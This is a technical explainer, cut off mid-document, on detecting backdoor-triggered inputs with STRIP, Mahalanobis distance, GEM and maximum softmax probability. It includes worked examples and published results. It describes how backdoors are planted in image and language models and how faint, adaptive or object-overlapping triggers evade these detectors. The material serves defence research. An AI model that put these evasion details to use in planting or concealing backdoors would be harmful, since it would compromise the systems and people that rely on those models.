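# Detecting backdoored inputs with STRIP, Mahalanobis distance, GEM and maximum softmax probability: how each works and where each fails

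## What a poisoned-input detector has to decide

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern or change chosen by the attacker. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant the backdoor with poisoned training samples, which contain the trigger and train the model to associate it with a single class, called the target class. Once the model is in use, the attacker can activate the backdoor with any input that contains the trigger, called a poisoned input.

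Someone who runs a model and cannot rule out a backdoor can still check each input as it arrives. Four detectors that do this are maximum softmax probability, STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation), Mahalanobis distance and GEM (Gaussian mixture based Energy Measurement). STRIP began as a backdoor defence, while the other three come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data. All four work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and most of the evidence about them concerns images.

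### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

The standard example is from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a network on 8,612 images to find US traffic signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and the target class was "speed limit". The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

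A gap of 0.7 percentage points would not alarm a buyer, and the buyer's own test images lack the trigger, so the model passes ordinary testing. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define an effective attack as one that keeps accuracy on clean inputs close to that of a clean model and has a high attack success rate. This rate is the share of triggered inputs from classes other than the target class that the model assigns to the target class.

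The backdoor did leave a visible trace in the traffic-sign network. Gu and colleagues averaged the activity of its last convolutional layer separately over clean and triggered images, and found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. This comparison requires triggered images, which a defender does not have.

### What the defender holds

In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the defender must judge one incoming input using a finished model and a clean validation set. They can query the model with any input but cannot change the model. The validation set is a small collection of trusted, trigger-free inputs (1,000 by default) from the same distribution as the clean training data. The defender has no training data and no example of the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes much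 the same, and also that the attacker has full access to the training data and the model and can freely choose the trigger's pattern, position and size.

In *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) allow the defender fewer clean inputs, ten per class or 100 for a ten-class problem. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a clean holdout set a standard assumption. Such a set is still the hardest item on the list to supply, because someone who downloads a model from a public repository has to collect inputs that match the training distribution without having seen the training data.

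Defenders also differ in how much of the model's computation they can access. A classifier's last layer before the class scores produces a vector of features. The classifier uses these features to compute raw class scores (logits), then applies the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Maximum softmax probability and STRIP need only those probabilities. Mahalanobis distance and GEM need the features, which a remote service rarely exposes. None of the four methods works in its standard form if the service returns only a class name.

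Whatever access a detector has, it relies on numbers computed by a network that the attacker may have trained. Fu and colleagues extract their features from the backdoored network because the defender has no other network. An attacker who expects a feature-based detector can therefore try to shape those features in advance.

Scanning a model for a backdoor is a separate task, because it judges the model as a whole rather than any particular input. Filtering training data is also a separate task, because the defender has the full suspect data set, including the poisoned samples, and can search it for what those samples have in common, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *SCR*.

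### A score, a threshold and three numbers

A detector has two parts, a score s(x) that turns an input x into a single number and a threshold τ. It flags x if s(x) ≥ τ. The four detectors differ in how they compute s(x). The defender picks τ using the scores of the clean validation set.

Xian and colleagues frame this decision as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the quantity the detector computes from an input follows the same distribution as it does for clean inputs. The alternative is only that it does not, because the defender doesn't know how triggered inputs are distributed and so can't test for the trigger specifically. A poisoned-input detector therefore looks for unusual inputs. It can flag a muddy stop sign with no trigger, and it will pass a poisoned input whose score looks ordinary.

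A small example illustrates the three figures researchers use to judge detectors. Suppose 20 clean inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, five poisoned inputs score 4.5, 12.5, 19.5, 22 and 25, and the threshold is 19.2.

- The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Only the clean input with score 20 is over the threshold, so the rate is 1 in 20, or 5%.
- The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of poisoned inputs flagged when 95% of clean inputs pass. Three of the five are over the threshold, which gives 60%. Fu and colleagues call this figure TPR95.
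- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random poisoned input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. There are 100 possible pairs here, and the poisoned input has the higher score in 4 + 12 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 75 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but can also make it misleading. If all five poisoned inputs scored 18.5, each would outrank 18 of the 20 clean inputs. The AUROC would rise to 0.90, but the detector would catch none of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

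The detection rate at 5% false alarms also sets a minimum for the AUROC. Each poisoned input caught at that rate must rank above at least 95% of the clean inputs, so the AUROC cannot be lower than 0.95 times the detection rate. In the example, this minimum is 0.57. It also applies to averages over several attacks, which makes it a quick way to check whether a published table is internally consistent.

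None of the three figures depends on how rare poisoned inputs are, but the work of handling alarms does. With 10,000 clean inputs and ten poisoned ones, the detector in the example would raise about 500 false alarms and six real ones. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how a defence affects a clean model.

### Reversed signs and names

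Papers differ on whether a high or low score is suspicious, and on which inputs count as "positive". Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often treat normal inputs as positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, report results both ways. Their "In" results treat normal inputs as positives and use the maximum softmax probability as the score, while their "Out" results treat unfamiliar inputs as positives and negate that score.

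Reversing both the labels and the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but reversing only one of them turns 0.75 into 0.25. An AUROC well below 0.5 in a published table may therefore come from reversing one by mistake, or poisoned inputs may really look more normal than clean ones by that score. A defender without a poisoned input cannot fix a real reversal by flipping the sign, because they cannot tell that the ranking is reversed.

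FPR95, which appears in OOD work such as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), also depends on which inputs count as positives. If clean inputs are the positives, it is the share of poisoned inputs that pass when 95% of clean inputs pass, which is 40% in the example. If poisoned inputs are the positives, it is the false alarm rate at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them. In the example, that requires catching all five poisoned inputs, which also flags 16 of the 20 clean inputs, or 80%.

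STRIP scores each input by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, and low entropy suggests that the input is poisoned. Gao and colleagues report a false rejection rate (FRR), which is the false alarm rate, and a false acceptance rate (FAR), which is the share of poisoned inputs that the detector misses. A FAR of 1% means that the detector caught 99% of the poisoned inputs. The abbreviation FAR is easy to misread as "false alarm rate".

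A single paper can also be inconsistent about what a high score means. Xian and colleagues describe their score as the chance that an input is clean, yet their rule flags inputs with high scores. The rule is the part to follow. Before comparing any two results, it is safest to check whether each method flags high or low scores.

### The attacks that appear in tests

Published tests draw on a common stock of attacks, most of them known by the name of the paper or method that introduced them.

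- Patch (BadNets): a small fixed pattern covers part of the image.
- Blended image (Blended): a fixed picture lies faintly over the whole image.
- TrojanNN: a fixed pattern is matched to the network so that it strongly excites certain neurons.
- Image warping (WaNet): a slight bending of the image is the trigger, with no added pattern.
- Sample-specific (SSBA, Dynamic): the trigger's pattern differs from input to input.
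- Source-specific (TaCT): the trigger works only on inputs from chosen classes.
- Clean-label (SIG): the poisoned training samples keep their correct labels, and the trigger is a pattern of wave-like stripes.
- Latent-space adaptive (Adaptive Blend, Adaptive Patch): poisoned and clean inputs have similar features.

These types overlap because they are based on different properties of an attack. "Clean-label", for instance, describes the training data, so it is little help to a defender in predicting what the input that later reaches the model will look like. Xian and colleagues group WaNet with the sample-specific attacks and TaCT with the adaptive ones. Abad and colleagues separately classify the labels, the variability of the trigger and the choice of source classes, although their text mistakenly uses "source-agnostic" for both kinds of source rule, apparently because of a misprint.

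Whether a person can spot an attack is a poor guide to whether a detector can. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as stealthy in the image but not in the features, and Adaptive Blend as the reverse, so a person inspecting images and a detector using features would miss different attacks.

### What each detector needs and costs

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that inference-time detectors, which work while the model is in use, add delay and raise false alarms. STRIP adds delay because it runs the model again on many altered copies of the input. Gao and colleagues used 100 copies in their main tests and found ten sufficient on a data set of German traffic signs. With ten copies, the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds of an ordinary prediction. The delay was much longer in a time-series forecasting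 test in *TimeGuard* (2026), where 200 samples took 278 seconds with STRIP and 2.5 seconds with no defence.

Mahalanobis distance and GEM, the score that Morteza and Li (2021) proposed in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, need only one run of the model, but calculating the score afterwards also takes time. In an out-of-distribution test with ten classes, Fu and colleagues measured 30.6 milliseconds per input for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6 for GEM. With 100 classes, both took about 56 milliseconds. Maximum softmax probability took 0.02 milliseconds with either number of classes.

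The table gives the suspicious direction for each score in its usual form. For the three OOD scores, that direction marks an input as unlike the training data. All four detectors also use the clean validation set to choose the threshold.

| Detector | What it measures | Suspicious value | Access it needs | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The probability of the model's top class | Low | Output probabilities | 1, the ordinary prediction |
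| STRIP | Average entropy of the predictions after blending the input with clean images | Low | Output probabilities, clean images to blend in, and freedom to submit altered inputs | 1 plus one per blended copy (10 to 100 copies) |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the features from the average features of clean inputs, scaled by their spread | High | Features, and clean inputs for fitting | 1 |
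| GEM | How well the features fit a set of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, one per class | Low | Features, and clean inputs sorted by class for fitting | 1 |

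## Using maximum softmax probability as the baseline

Maximum softmax probability is the simplest of the four detectors, since the model computes the score anyway. A classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax probability, and the detector flags the input if that probability is low. Written so that a high score is suspicious, the score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

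and z_k is the logit for class k.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They designed it to detect misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, not backdoored ones, and left adversarial examples, which an attacker alters to fool a model, to a separate paper.

Maximum softmax probability is good at detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, the tasks it was proposed for. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC on blog posts was only 0.61. That is a bad sign for backdoor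 detection, because a poisoned input is often a clean input with a few changed pixels.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading the probability as a measure of certainty. Their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The detector still separated noise from digits, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. Detection depends only on clean inputs scoring higher than the inputs to be flagged, and a backdoor can reverse that order by making triggered inputs score higher than clean ones.

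### From logits to an alarm

Suppose a classifier labels traffic signs as stop, speed limit or warning. Its top probability is below 0.80 on 5% of the clean validation images, so the defender flags any input below that threshold. The logits in this example are invented.

| Input | Logits (stop, speed limit, warning) | Top probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 (stop) | Passes |
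| Muddy stop sign, no trigger | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.547 (stop) | Flagged |
| Stop sign with the trigger | 2, 10, 0 | 0.9996 (speed limit) | Passes |

For the muddy sign, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52. The maximum softmax probability is therefore 7.39 / 13.52 = 0.547. The network classifies the sign correctly, but with low confidence, so the detector raises a false alarm.

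The poisoned sign has the same stop logit as the muddy one, so the network's output still contains some evidence of a stop sign. Softmax hides this evidence because it turns a gap of g between two logits into odds of exp(g) to 1. A gap of 8 gives the speed-limit class odds of almost 3,000 to 1 over stop. The poisoned input therefore gets the least suspicious score of the three, and no threshold can flag it without also flagging the ordinary stop sign.

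### Why backdoor training produces confidence

The detector assumes that an abnormal input makes the model unsure, but this assumption is unreliable even without an attacker. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the score measures uncertainty about which known class to choose, not about whether the input belongs to any of them. A photograph that contains several objects is a normal input with an uncertain label. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based detectors distinguish such photographs from images of classes absent from the training data, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

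Image models also often made confident mistakes on unfamiliar images. Across 14 models, detectors using maximum softmax probability accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a theoretical reason, proving that the score does not track how common an input is in the training distribution.

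A backdoored model should be expected to misclassify triggered inputs with high confidence. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a loss of −log p, where p is the probability they give to the training label, which for a poisoned sample is the target class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.05 when p is 0.95, and approaches zero only as p approaches 1. Training therefore keeps raising p long after the target class has become the most probable. A fixed trigger also makes high confidence easy to reach, because it is a much simpler cue than the varied appearance of a real stop sign.

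In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) planted a patch backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and gradually increased the share of poisoned training samples. The attack success rate and the model's confidence on the poisoned samples rose together. When the success rate reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned samples and 0.92 on clean samples of the target class. They then tried five attacks, each with enough poisoning to succeed more than 95% of the time, and in every case most poisoned samples had higher confidence than clean ones. These were training samples, so the figures are indirect evidence about new inputs, on which a model may be somewhat less confident.

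### Triggers on random noise

A trigger can make random noise harder for this detector to catch, even though noise should be an easy case because it looks nothing like the training data. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) added triggers from eight attacks, including BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and SSBA, to unfamiliar inputs such as Gaussian noise. Backdoored classifiers gave these inputs significantly higher top probabilities than a clean classifier did, regardless of the type of trigger.

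Mirzaei and colleagues used this observation to build TRODO, a scanner that tests whole models for backdoors. A scanner does not have the trigger, so TRODO substitutes small changes to unfamiliar images, choosing each change to raise the model's top probability. It then averages the rise, and a large average suggests a backdoor. Mirzaei and colleagues limited the changes to the smallest size that raised a clean reference model's average top probability to 0.5.

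The TRODO tests covered five image data sets and two kinds of backdoor, one that sends every input to a single target class and one that gives each class its own target. Each combination had 320 models, 160 of them clean and 20 for each of the eight attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. For backdoors with a single target class, TRODO judged 90.7% of models correctly when it had a few clean samples and 79.4% when it had none, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, accuracy with clean samples was still 88.8%.

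Those are percentages of models, and TRODO's substitute trigger need not resemble the real one, so they support the noise experiment only indirectly. Still, they suggest that regions of misplaced confidence are a common side effect of backdoor training, even when the attacker poisons very little of the data.

### Flagging unusually high confidence

Reversing the rule to flag high probabilities would catch overconfident poisoned inputs, but it would also flag many clean ones, because training pushes their top probabilities towards 1 as well. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 clean validation images have a top probability of at least 0.9996, the value for the poisoned stop sign. A threshold that catches the sign would then give a false alarm rate of 30%. To keep the rate at 5%, the defender would have to raise the threshold until only 50 clean images exceeded it, and the poisoned sign would pass.

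At a 5% false alarm rate, the reversed rule catches a poisoned input only if the model is more confident about it than about 95% of clean inputs. An average of 0.95 against 0.92 is far from enough to show that. Flagging both very low and very high probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because the 5% of false alarms must then be split between the two ends.

Rounding adds to the problem by giving different inputs identical scores, which no threshold can separate. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability becomes exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 higher than every other, and a service that reports two decimal places rounds everything above 0.995 to 1.00. A defender who can see the logits can avoid these ties by comparing the gaps between logits instead.

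Wang, Yao and colleagues built their defence on the confidence gap, but it does more than flag confident samples. For each class, they learn an image patch that changes the model's prediction on the most confident training samples, then apply it to the least confident ones. In the target class, the patch tends to work by damaging the trigger, so it has much less effect on samples without one. This requires the training data, which a defender checking incoming inputs usually lacks.

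The reversed rule is more promising for models that generate text, because they produce a probability for every token (a word or part of a word). *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a top probability above 0.99. A backdoored model tends to assign very high probability to each token of the attacker's chosen text, whereas normal text usually includes a point where several continuations are plausible. On one question-answering data set, the method's detection rate for a backdoored Llama model averaged 99.4%, with 1.7% false alarms.

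Even there, the rule fails when the model is just as confident on clean inputs. With a Qwen model on another set of questions, the average false alarm rate was 18.6%, perhaps because the model had already trained on similar questions. An image classifier gives the defender even less information because it makes only one prediction per input, rather than a sequence of predictions in which confidence might drop on a clean input.

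For classifiers, a better way to use confidence is to alter the input or the model and check whether the confidence persists. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies an image's pixel values. In backdoored models, average confidence on clean images fell as the multiplier grew, while confidence on poisoned images stayed fairly stable. *IBD-PSC* (2024) found a similar difference after scaling up some of the model's parameters. STRIP similarly measures confidence after blending the input with clean images.

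### When the baseline still works

The original rule can catch a backdoor that the model has learned only weakly. If the trigger raised the speed-limit logit to 5 while the stop logit was 4, the top probability would be 0.73 and the detector would flag the sign. A blurred or partly hidden trigger might have the same effect. But weak backdoors also fail more often, so the baseline is likely to be most useful against the least damaging attacks.

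Some attacks, however, succeed without making the model especially confident. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in LLaMA 3-8B, a language model, so that adding one word to a film review changed the model's judgement of it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews was 97%. Yet just before the model gave its judgement, its top probability in the final layers was lower for poisoned reviews than for clean ones. A rule that flags low-confidence inputs would therefore be more likely to flag the poisoned reviews. But the probabilities covered the model's whole vocabulary, and the difference might shrink or disappear in a classifier that chooses only between "positive" and "negative".

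The baseline is also useful in a published comparison because it shows how well confidence alone separates backdoored inputs from clean ones. A more complex detector adds little if the baseline does well and their results are similar. When the baseline's AUROC is close to 0.5, confidence doesn't help rank the inputs, so a detector that succeeds must be using other information. In Fu and colleagues' backdoor tests, the baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 and averaged 0.55.

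Fu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.91 for a CIFAR-10 model when the same code is used on ordinary out-of-distribution images. This makes it less likely that a value as low as 0.30 comes from a simple sign error.

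## Running STRIP: blending an input with clean images and measuring entropy

STRIP tests whether the model stays confident when the defender blends the incoming image with several clean ones. A blend of a stop sign and a warning sign contains evidence for both classes, so the prediction should become less certain. If the stop sign carries a trigger, most of the blends still contain it, and the model keeps choosing the target class with high confidence.

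Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to exploit the fact that an ordinary backdoor's trigger works on any image. This helps the attacker, but it also means the trigger works on a blended image, on which the model would otherwise be unlikely to make a confident prediction.

### From one input to one score

For each incoming image x, the defender takes these steps:

1. Make N copies of x.
2. Draw N images at random from the clean validation set and blend one into each copy.
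3. Run the model on the blended copies and keep the softmax probabilities.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of each prediction.
5. Average the N entropies.
6. Flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

If p_{n,k} is the probability of class k for blended copy n, the score is

H(x) = (1/N) Σ_n H_n, where H_n = −Σ_k p_{n,k} log₂ p_{n,k}

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one class has all the probability. Its maximum is log₂ of the number of classes, reached when every class is equally likely. This is 1.58 bits for three classes, 3.32 for ten and 5.43 for 43.

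The next example uses the three traffic-sign classes and only four copies. The probabilities are invented and listed in the order stop, speed limit, warning.

| Image blended in | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stop sign | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Speed-limit sign | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.09 |
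| Warning sign | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.02, 0.93, 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Second speed-limit sign | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | | **1.10** | | **0.19** |

For the second clean blend, the calculation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36. If clean validation images have an average score of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a threshold of 0.59 gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that threshold, the clean sign passes and the poisoned one raises an alarm. STRIP catches the poisoned sign because the model is too confident about it, which is also why maximum softmax probability missed a sign like this.

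The score measures how uncertain each prediction is, not how much the predicted class varies between copies. The two are easy to confuse because Gao and colleagues introduce the idea with a handwritten 8 whose predicted digit changes with each overlay. Suppose the model had labelled the four clean blends stop, speed limit, warning and speed limit, each with a probability of 0.98. The predicted class would have varied, but the average entropy would be only 0.16 bits, so STRIP would wrongly flag the clean sign as backdoored.

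### Choosing the copies, the blend and the threshold

**Number of copies.** Gao and colleagues suggest increasing the number of copies, N, until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops falling noticeably. The part of this spread that comes from the random choice of overlays shrinks as N grows, but the part that comes from real differences between images does not. If the two parts have standard deviations of 0.6 (for a single copy) and 0.2, the total is √(0.2² + 0.6²/N), which is 0.63 with one copy, 0.28 with ten and 0.21 with 100, so the first ten copies bring most of the reduction. The defender needs to use the same N for validation and incoming images because the threshold depends on the spread.

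**Blending strength.** Without an overlay, every copy is identical to the input, so the score is just the entropy of the ordinary prediction. The score contains no information about the input if the overlay completely replaces it. TrojanZoo, a software toolkit for backdoor research, has an *input filtering* module that defaults to a strength of 0.5, 64 overlays and a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues used a weighted blend, while Guo and colleagues write a plain sum of the two images. A plain sum can push bright areas past the maximum pixel value, and any detail there is lost if the software caps the values.

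A defender can use clean images to check whether a blend is strong enough to make the model uncertain, but needs a poisoned input to check whether a trigger would survive the blend.

**Overlay images.** The overlays come from the clean validation set because an overlay with a trigger could make the model confident about every image it is blended with, including clean ones. When scoring the validation images, the defender should avoid blending an image with itself, since that leaves it unchanged. Overlays from the input's own class are less useful, as the first row of the example shows. If overlays are drawn at random from equally common classes, a third of them will be from the input's class for a three-class model, but only about 2% for a 43-class model.

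Other kinds of data need different changes. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio, and *SpeechGuard* (2026) adds signals to sound waveforms. *IDEA* (2026) includes STRIP in tests on software agents.

**Threshold.** Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clean scores and take the threshold from its lower tail. The threshold is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations for a 5% false alarm rate, or minus 2.326 standard deviations for 1%. One of their CIFAR-10 models had a clean mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a threshold of 0.27 at the 1% rate, close to the 0.28 they report.

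A bell curve fitted to the clean entropies can put the threshold below zero, and because entropy is never negative, the detector then flags nothing. This happened when Gao and colleagues set the false alarm rate to 0.05% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, another ready-made version, avoids the bell curve by using the smallest and largest clean entropies as limits, but a single odd validation image can then determine a limit. Ranking the clean scores is safer and can come with a guarantee on false alarms.

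### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned images, with 100 blended copies of each image. The triggers ranged from a square of nine pixels in the corner of a digit to a heart as large as the whole image. Every backdoor worked on more than 99.8% of triggered images.

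| Data set and trigger | Average clean entropy (bits) | Maximum possible | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Poisoned inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 3.32 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 3.32 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 3.32 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 5.43 | 0.081 | 0% |

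At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed less than 1% of poisoned inputs on average, but not with the small square trigger on MNIST. There, Gao and colleagues had to accept 3% false alarms to bring the misses down to 0.75%, although they say a 1% rate always kept misses below 1%. Clean and poisoned inputs were much more clearly separated on CIFAR-10. With the small trigger, the lowest score for a clean input was 0.029 bits, while the highest for a poisoned input was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

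The average entropy for clean inputs is lower than the usual explanation of STRIP suggests. Guo and colleagues describe the prediction for a blend of two clean images as close to uniform, which on MNIST would mean an entropy of about 3.3 bits. The measured average was about 0.2 bits, roughly what a prediction of 97% for one digit and 3% for another would give. The MNIST model still made fairly confident predictions for most blends, and STRIP worked only because poisoned inputs had even lower entropy.

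This small margin may explain why the depth of the network mattered. The MNIST model had two convolutional layers. When an eight-layer network replaced it, STRIP caught every input with the square trigger at the same 1% rate. On CIFAR-10, using a shallow network raised the share of large-trigger inputs that STRIP missed from zero to 0.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a deeper network memorises the trigger more strongly and also reacts more to changes in a clean image.

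Of ten poisoned images that STRIP missed on the shallow CIFAR-10 network, six had failed to activate the backdoor. A miss rate that counts every image containing the trigger can therefore overstate the danger.

### Variants, and an attack on the entropy score

Gao and colleagues then tested several variants of the attack on CIFAR-10. With triggers that were 50% to 80% transparent, STRIP missed no backdoored inputs at a 0.5% false alarm rate, and at 90% transparency it missed 0.1%. It did equally well when one model had ten triggers, whether they shared a target class or each had its own, missing at most 0.1% of inputs for any class.

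STRIP also detected a faint cartoon covering the entire image, but by a narrow margin. The lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest poisoned score was 0.0024. Gao and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed poisoned images, which requires a threshold between those two scores. A defender using the normal fit would still catch the poisoned images, but with the usual false alarms.

An attack designed to evade STRIP was more successful. It gave poisoned and clean inputs similar entropies and still worked 99.95% of the time. However, it also raised the clean entropies above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and they no longer followed a bell curve. With an ordinary backdoor using the same trigger, clean inputs averaged 1.11 bits. A defender can therefore spot this attack by plotting the clean entropies, without any poisoned inputs, though it helps to know what is normal for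 a similar model. Other such attacks may not leave so obvious a sign, and *TED++* (2025) names adaptive attacks as a weakness of STRIP.

### When the trigger does not survive blending

STRIP assumes that the trigger still works after blending, whatever image the defender adds. The assumption fails if the overlay hides or distorts the trigger. It also fails if the trigger depends on the image that carries it, which is the concern with warped, sample-specific and source-specific triggers.

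STRIP can detect a trigger that works in only some of the blended copies. In the traffic-sign example, suppose that blends with a working trigger score 0.1 and the others score 1.0, like clean blends. If the trigger works in a share q of the copies, the average score is 1.0 − 0.9q. This falls below the threshold of 0.59 once q reaches about 46%, so STRIP still flags the input when the trigger fails in half of the copies. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% moves the threshold to 0.42, and the trigger then has to work in about 64% of the copies for STRIP to detect it.

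STRIP missed many poisoned inputs in a much larger test. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) ran it on 376 backdoored models with fixed triggers, including patches in different positions, noise and photo filters. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP caught an average of 87.8% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR-10, 71.9% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), 49.8% on MNIST and 26.2% on GTSRB. Detection rates varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 24 to 37 percentage points.

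The GTSRB figure is especially striking because Gao and colleagues had missed no backdoored inputs on that data set. The threshold could explain part of the gap, since the false alarm rate was 0.0%, lower than intended. But Kiourti and colleagues compared results across all thresholds and concluded that none would separate clean and backdoored inputs well.

Their example images show that blending can disable a trigger. When the overlay was white where the trigger lay, the trigger almost vanished and the model predicted the overlay's class. In other blends, the model predicted a class that was neither the target class nor the class of either original image.

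A trigger's position also matters. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, argue that STRIP works when the trigger is in a corner and fails when it overlaps the main object, because blending changes the trigger's texture. This doesn't always hold, because STRIP detected the heart and cartoon picture triggers, which both overlapped the object. Those triggers were as large as the image, so an overlay was unlikely to hide a whole trigger. A small patch on the main object is probably harder to detect.

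STRIP's failure is easy to see in an entropy histogram that includes poisoned inputs. When STRIP works, they form a narrow peak near zero, to the left of a broad hump of clean inputs. As the trigger fails in more of the blended copies, the peak spreads to the right and merges with the hump. For some GTSRB models with a trigger on the main part of the image, Kiourti and colleagues found that poisoned inputs had higher entropy than clean ones, which reverses the ranking. A defender can plot only the clean hump, which may look normal even when STRIP is failing.

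### Faint triggers

Blending should be especially likely to hide faint triggers. Suppose a trigger brightens a pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An equal blend halves this to 0.1, while the overlay can shift the same pixel by as much as 0.5. The trigger may then be too weak for the model to respond to it.

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested STRIP on three models with deliberately faint triggers. The Fashion-MNIST trigger was four thin bars in the corners, and the other two were 4 × 4-pixel squares. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned images.

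| Data set | Trigger intensity | Attack success rate | Poisoned inputs STRIP caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 99.47% | 63.40% | 32.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.77% | 96.32% | 10.43% |
| GTSRB | 0.2 | 97.89% | 73.95% | 11.20% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the misses to blending, which they say destroys a faint trigger and leaves the poisoned input with an entropy similar to a clean one's. The results fit this explanation, since STRIP did best against the strongest trigger and worst against the weakest. But the three tests also used different networks and images, so they do not isolate the effect of trigger intensity. The transparency tests by Gao and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, since STRIP caught 99.9% of inputs with a trigger that was 90% transparent.

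Faint triggers also can't explain the false alarms, because clean images contain no trigger. On Fashion-MNIST, STRIP flagged almost a third of clean images, and it flagged poisoned images less than twice as often. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would have caught fewer poisoned inputs than the table shows. The model was probably too confident about many clean blends, or the threshold was too high.

Xue and colleagues instead propose adding one small, fixed change to every input. They compute it from 300 clean images so that it alters the model's prediction for most clean inputs but barely affects a trigger. The detector flags an input if its predicted class stays the same. On CIFAR-10, this method caught 99.76% of poisoned inputs, against 96.32% for STRIP, at a similar false alarm rate of 10.18%. The advantage was much larger with the fainter triggers, which supports the idea that a gentler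 change preserves them better.

### When blending leaves clean predictions confident

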